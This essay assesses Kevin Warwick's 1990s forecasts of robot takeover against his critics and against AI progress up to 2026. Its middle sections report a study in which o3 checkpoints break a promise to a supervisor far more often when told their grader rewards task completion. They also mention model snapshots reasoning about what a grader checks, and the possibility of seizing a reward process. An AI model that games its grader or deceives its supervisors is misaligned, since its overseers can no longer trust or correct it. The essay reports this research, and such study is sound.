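Warwick's forecasts are hard to establish because the most precise ones come from publishers and reporters. In his own 1997 article he says only that machines will reach human level "in the not too distant future". According to the publisher's description of the first edition, he had already built robots with the brain power of a wasp, would soon have one with the brain power of a cat, and could have robots as intelligent as humans in 10 years. Another version of the description gives five years for the cat-level robot and 10 to 50 years for robots more intelligent than people.

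| Forecast | Source | Software in late 2026 | Physical robots in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995: a computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | Connor, reporting Warwick's talk | Met early | The forecast concerned computers |
| 1995: machines could begin to take over by 2100 | Connor, reporting Warwick's talk | Open | Open |
| Probably 1995: robots as intelligent as humans within 15 years | Tech Monitor, from the *Daily Telegraph* | Missed the date | Missed |
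| 1997: wasp level now, cat level soon, perhaps human level in 10 years | Publisher of Warwick's book | Missed the date for human level | Missed |
| 1997: insect level now, cat level within five years, beyond human level in 10 to 50 years | Publisher, second blurb | Beyond people at many tasks; the period runs to 2047 | Cat level missed; beyond human level still open |
| 1999: computer brains roughly equal or exceed human ones in 20 to 30 years | Salon, paraphrasing Warwick | Largely met | Not met; the period runs to 2029 |
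| 2013: perhaps a robot with a brain the size of a human one in 10 to 15 years | BBVA OpenMind, the interviewer's summary | No agreed way to compare sizes | Not met; the period runs to 2028 |

The 1995 forecast about "some" thinking abilities was easy to meet, since chess machines could already beat some of the best players, as Warwick pointed out in the same talk. The forecast he gave Salon in 1999 was harder to meet, but for software it has held up well. As of late 2026, the best AI programs match or beat human experts at a great deal of mathematics and programming, although their abilities are uneven. People who laughed at the 20-to-30-year figure were wrong about software.

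The blurbs were wrong even about the robots of 1997. A wasp flies, hunts, builds a nest and finds its way back to it. A robot that sorted everything around it into five situations was nowhere near that. Robots didn't reach cat level in 2002 either, and they still haven't. Four-legged robots can now trot over rough ground, but none can survive on its own in an unfamiliar neighbourhood as a stray cat does.

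Even small groups of learning robots remain a research problem. On 17 November 2026, a news item beside Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* announced a new reinforcement learning method for robot swarms. Its advertised benefit was that behaviours learned in simulation transfer reliably to real robots.

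## Did the robots support the warning?

In his 1999 review, Andrew doubted the conclusion Warwick drew from the Dwarfs. He accepted that they had learned and that machines could show "non-trivial learning behaviour", but thought Warwick underestimated how much more flexible and powerful biological adaptation was than anything machines had yet shown.

### From a Dwarf to a rival

Andrew did see a point in building the robots. Someone who simulates a robot can easily assume that objects and conditions are more uniform than they really are, whereas a physical robot has to cope with stray echoes and slippery floors. He distrusted simulated evolution for the same reason, since its environments resemble the real world even less. The Dwarfs, though "primitive", gave him "some feeling" for the processes that might one day make machines a threat. This modest praise is about right, because a robot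 that learns on a real floor shows that its learning rule can survive noise, but not how much more the rule could learn.

In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop, a former colleague of Warwick's at Reading, recalls the 1997 forecast that robots would progress from insect to cat to human intelligence. He didn't endorse it then and still doesn't. He argues that too many AI researchers have committed what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, crediting the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the first-step fallacy. They treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. Similarly, a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon but can't reach it by climbing trees.

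The Dwarfs' learning method was also limited because it kept a separate list of probabilities for each situation, so a robot that learned what to do in one situation learned nothing about the others. That was fine for five situations, but if the designers had kept all 16.8 million combinations of sonar readings separate, testing each one ten times, at one trial a second, would have taken more than five years of non-stop driving. One more sensor of the same kind would have raised that to about 1,360 years. To get from a robot that avoids walls to anything like a cat, someone had to find a way for machines to apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones, a problem the fuzzy automata didn't address.

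Researchers have since made much progress on it with large neural networks, which they often train partly by reinforcement learning. Warwick's expectations for software have held up fairly well, and anyone who took the first-step fallacy as proof that software would never match human experts was wrong. Bishop's criticism still stands, because the fallacy is about what an early success can show, and the Dwarfs were little evidence for what Warwick expected.

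### Whose goals does a robot pursue?

Bishop also doubts that a robot could want to rule anyone. He writes that any goal it seems to have is at best "the reflection of a deep rooted longing in its designer". On that view, a robot would have no reason to try to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to.

This describes the Dwarfs very well, since their designers wrote both scoring rules and the robots had no way to acquire a third.

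This is less true of learning machines in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. They then test language models for a more worrying version of this. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to score well with the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart.

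The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They took checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

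| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points at the earlier checkpoint and 78 at the later one. In 14 further tests on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models on average sided more with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that training had simply made the models more suggestible.

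The checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both versions reduced promise-breaking at the earlier checkpoint.

Bishop could reply that OpenAI built the grader, so the goal still came from the designers. In a sense it did, but it is hard to call it their longing, since developers don't want a model that sides with its grader against them. That is enough for Warwick's warning, which requires only that machines can end up pursuing something their makers did not choose. Breaking promises in a coding test is still far from dominating humanity. Højmark and colleagues say an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the reward process itself, but their experiment doesn't show a model doing so.

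The o3 result does not make the Dwarfs better evidence for Warwick's warning. It depends on a model that can represent its grader as separate from the task and act on what it has read about that grader. A Dwarf had 45 probabilities, and none of them represented the scoring rules or the people who wrote them. If an engineer had changed the rules, the robot's behaviour would have changed only after new trials. The Dwarfs and o3 both learned from scores, but the strength of the evidence from o3 does not depend on the Dwarfs.

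### What did Warwick mean by intelligence?

Don Braben, who reviewed *March of the Machines* for *New Scientist* in May 1997, complained that Warwick never clearly defined intelligence, although his whole thesis depended on it. Andrew thought that for most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate. That definition makes it trivially true that the most intelligent beings dominate, so the claim can't be used to predict whether a machine that is good at arithmetic or chess will gain any power.

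In his 2000 book *QI*, Warwick instead described intelligence as "a complex multi-dimensional facility", according to Times Higher Education, and proposed a "hypersphere" test that people could tailor to the abilities they cared about. This avoids the circularity, but if intelligence has many dimensions and each person may weigh them differently, there may be no single point at which machines overtake people. Warwick would have done better to drop the word "intelligence" and name the abilities that matter in a struggle for control, such as planning, persuasion and the use of weapons.

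Warwick's language about machines caused similar trouble. In the *New Statesman* in April 1997, John Durant picked out Warwick's claim that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had deliberately let the world champion Garry Kasparov win. Deep Blue had lost their 1996 match after winning the first game. Durant wasn't sure how seriously to take such claims, and it is hard to see how a program built to search for good chess moves could have decided to lose. He also argued that people use computers, not the other way round. This was a fair description of 1997, but it didn't address what might happen in the future.

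On BBC Radio 4 in May 1997, Warwick said that the Dwarfs, which were simple robots, produced complex behaviours, such as learning and communicating, and that "from that, leaders emerge". In *2001 and all that*, a radio review for the *Independent*, Hanks (1997) complained that nobody on the programme asked whether a word like "leadership" made sense for robots. A leader in the flocking program was only a robot with nothing to follow, and it had no authority over the others. Hanks also thought the step from these robots to a machine takeover "remained fuzzy".

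The boldest description was of robots "as conscious as a slug". In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, Bishop (2004) attributes to Warwick a 2002 claim that researchers had already developed such robots, and elsewhere says that they were from Reading. The comparison is hard to assess because there is no agreed way to measure consciousness in slugs or robots.

Bishop was already arguing against the idea of conscious computers before that remark. In October 2000, while he and Warwick worked in the same department, he gave a talk called "Dancing with Pixies", which the technology site The Register covered with some glee in *Colleague kicks Captain Cyborg in the nuts*. His argument starts by supposing that a robot feels something purely because its program passes through a certain series of states. With a fixed input, the program can follow only one path, say Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2, Q3. A cup of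 tea also passes through a series of physical states, S1 to S6. If S1 and S4 are labelled Q1, S2 and S5 are labelled Q2, and S3 and S6 are labelled Q3, the tea has gone through the same series as the program. If the series is enough to produce a feeling, the tea has the feeling too, and so does everything else in the universe. Bishop finds this unbelievable, so he rejects the supposition.

The philosopher David Chalmers objects that the robot, unlike the tea, would have behaved differently if its input had been different. Bishop answers by imagining a line of robots, each with a few more unused branches removed from its program than the last, and asks what would happen to the feeling along the way. The reply is ingenious, but someone who thinks experience depends partly on what a system could have done needn't accept it.

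Warwick's warning doesn't depend on machines being conscious. He wrote in 1997 that machines "may never be conscious in the way humans are" but could still become far more intelligent than humans. The automatic defence system he described could start a war without being conscious.

### People would have machines too

Andrew says that if some machines did turn against people, the contest would be between "a breakaway machine faction" and people working with "loyal or enslaved machines", which makes a takeover look rather less likely. In the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva similarly called Warwick's predictions of a robot rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They saw machines as artificial organs that extend what people can do, and expected programmers to give any AI human goals. They accepted that some might go wrong, but said society already copes with human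 maniacs.

This is a good objection if failures are rare and unrelated, but it is weaker if similar training methods make many machines go wrong in the same way. A loyal machine is much less useful as a guard if it shares the fault of the machine it is guarding against. Højmark and colleagues point to signs of reward-seeking in models from different companies. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output accordingly.

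In Warwick's own war scenario, both countries have machines on their side, and he still describes the people as pawns in a chess game.

Andrew was more worried about disasters that could happen without machines rebelling. He wrote that people can persist in a disastrous course while nominally in control, and that intelligent machines could speed them along it. People might play down a machine's side effects because they liked its benefits, as he thought they had with cars, or they might come to depend on a reliable system and then run into an unforeseen bug. He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate takeover soon, but he also thought readers should take the warning seriously.

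Bishop has a similar fear about autonomous weapons, which he thinks could escalate a conflict through what he calls "artificial stupidity". As a light-hearted example, he cites two competing pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a scholarly book about flies to $23,698,655.93 in April 2011. Neither program was intelligent or had desires. Bishop and Andrew therefore share much of Warwick's concern about handing decisions to machines, but they think doing so can cause harm even if the machines are no cleverer than people.

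### Will people always have something that computers lack?

Warwick thought it arrogant to argue that humans would always be more intelligent than machines, according to a profile in Times Higher Education. Bishop argues that computers will always lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He concludes that a person working with an AI will remain more powerful than the AI on its own.

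He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room for his point about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of them, and Searle argues that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. Even if Searle is right, this offers little protection, because a machine could still outwit people without understanding them.

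The claim about insight comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who based it on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel considered systems of formal rules that can express elementary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could list. For any such system, F, he showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F is consistent, G is true but F can't prove it. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that G is true, so they must be doing something that no program can do.

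The weak point is the condition that F is consistent. A mathematician who doesn't know whether F is consistent can't see that G is true, and for a complicated system there may be no way to be sure. A program can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, so the person and the program seem to be in much the same position. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked arguments of this kind at length.

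By late 2026, AI programs had proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. These results don't directly refute Penrose, because they have ordinary proofs and his argument concerns statements that a given formal system can't prove. But they seriously weaken Bishop's use of the argument. He accepted that computers would keep improving at particular tasks, such as chess and weather forecasting, but expected people to go on supplying creative insight that the software lacked. AI programs either have the insight needed to settle a famous open problem or can settle one without it.

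### Was Warwick a good spokesman?

Warwick's suitability to explain AI to the public is a separate question from whether his warning was correct. In December 2000, Colton and the committee of the AI society criticised both Warwick and Penrose, calling them "computologers" who used computer science to predict the future much as astrologers use astronomy. They were harder on Warwick, and said he could have got the same effect as his 1998 implant by pinning a badge to his shirt.

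Their complaint contained little argument against the forecast itself. They said most AI researchers disagreed with Warwick, which was a reason for caution, but they didn't explain where his reasoning failed. They also said they avoided long-term predictions about AI, so they offered no rival forecast.

Times Higher Education reported that the committee considered complaining to the advertising regulator because the Royal Institution had described Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. The committee was also thinking of holding a "robots won't rule" conference. Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, said that 28 complaints had arrived and that a number of them looked remarkably similar. He called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said that the lectures were meant to enthuse young people, not to showcase Warwick's research.

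Rayner (2001) defended the lectures themselves in *A Christmas cheer*, a letter to the same paper. He wrote that he had attended all of them with his youngest son and found them "balanced and thought-provoking". The committee had apparently written its complaint before hearing the lectures.
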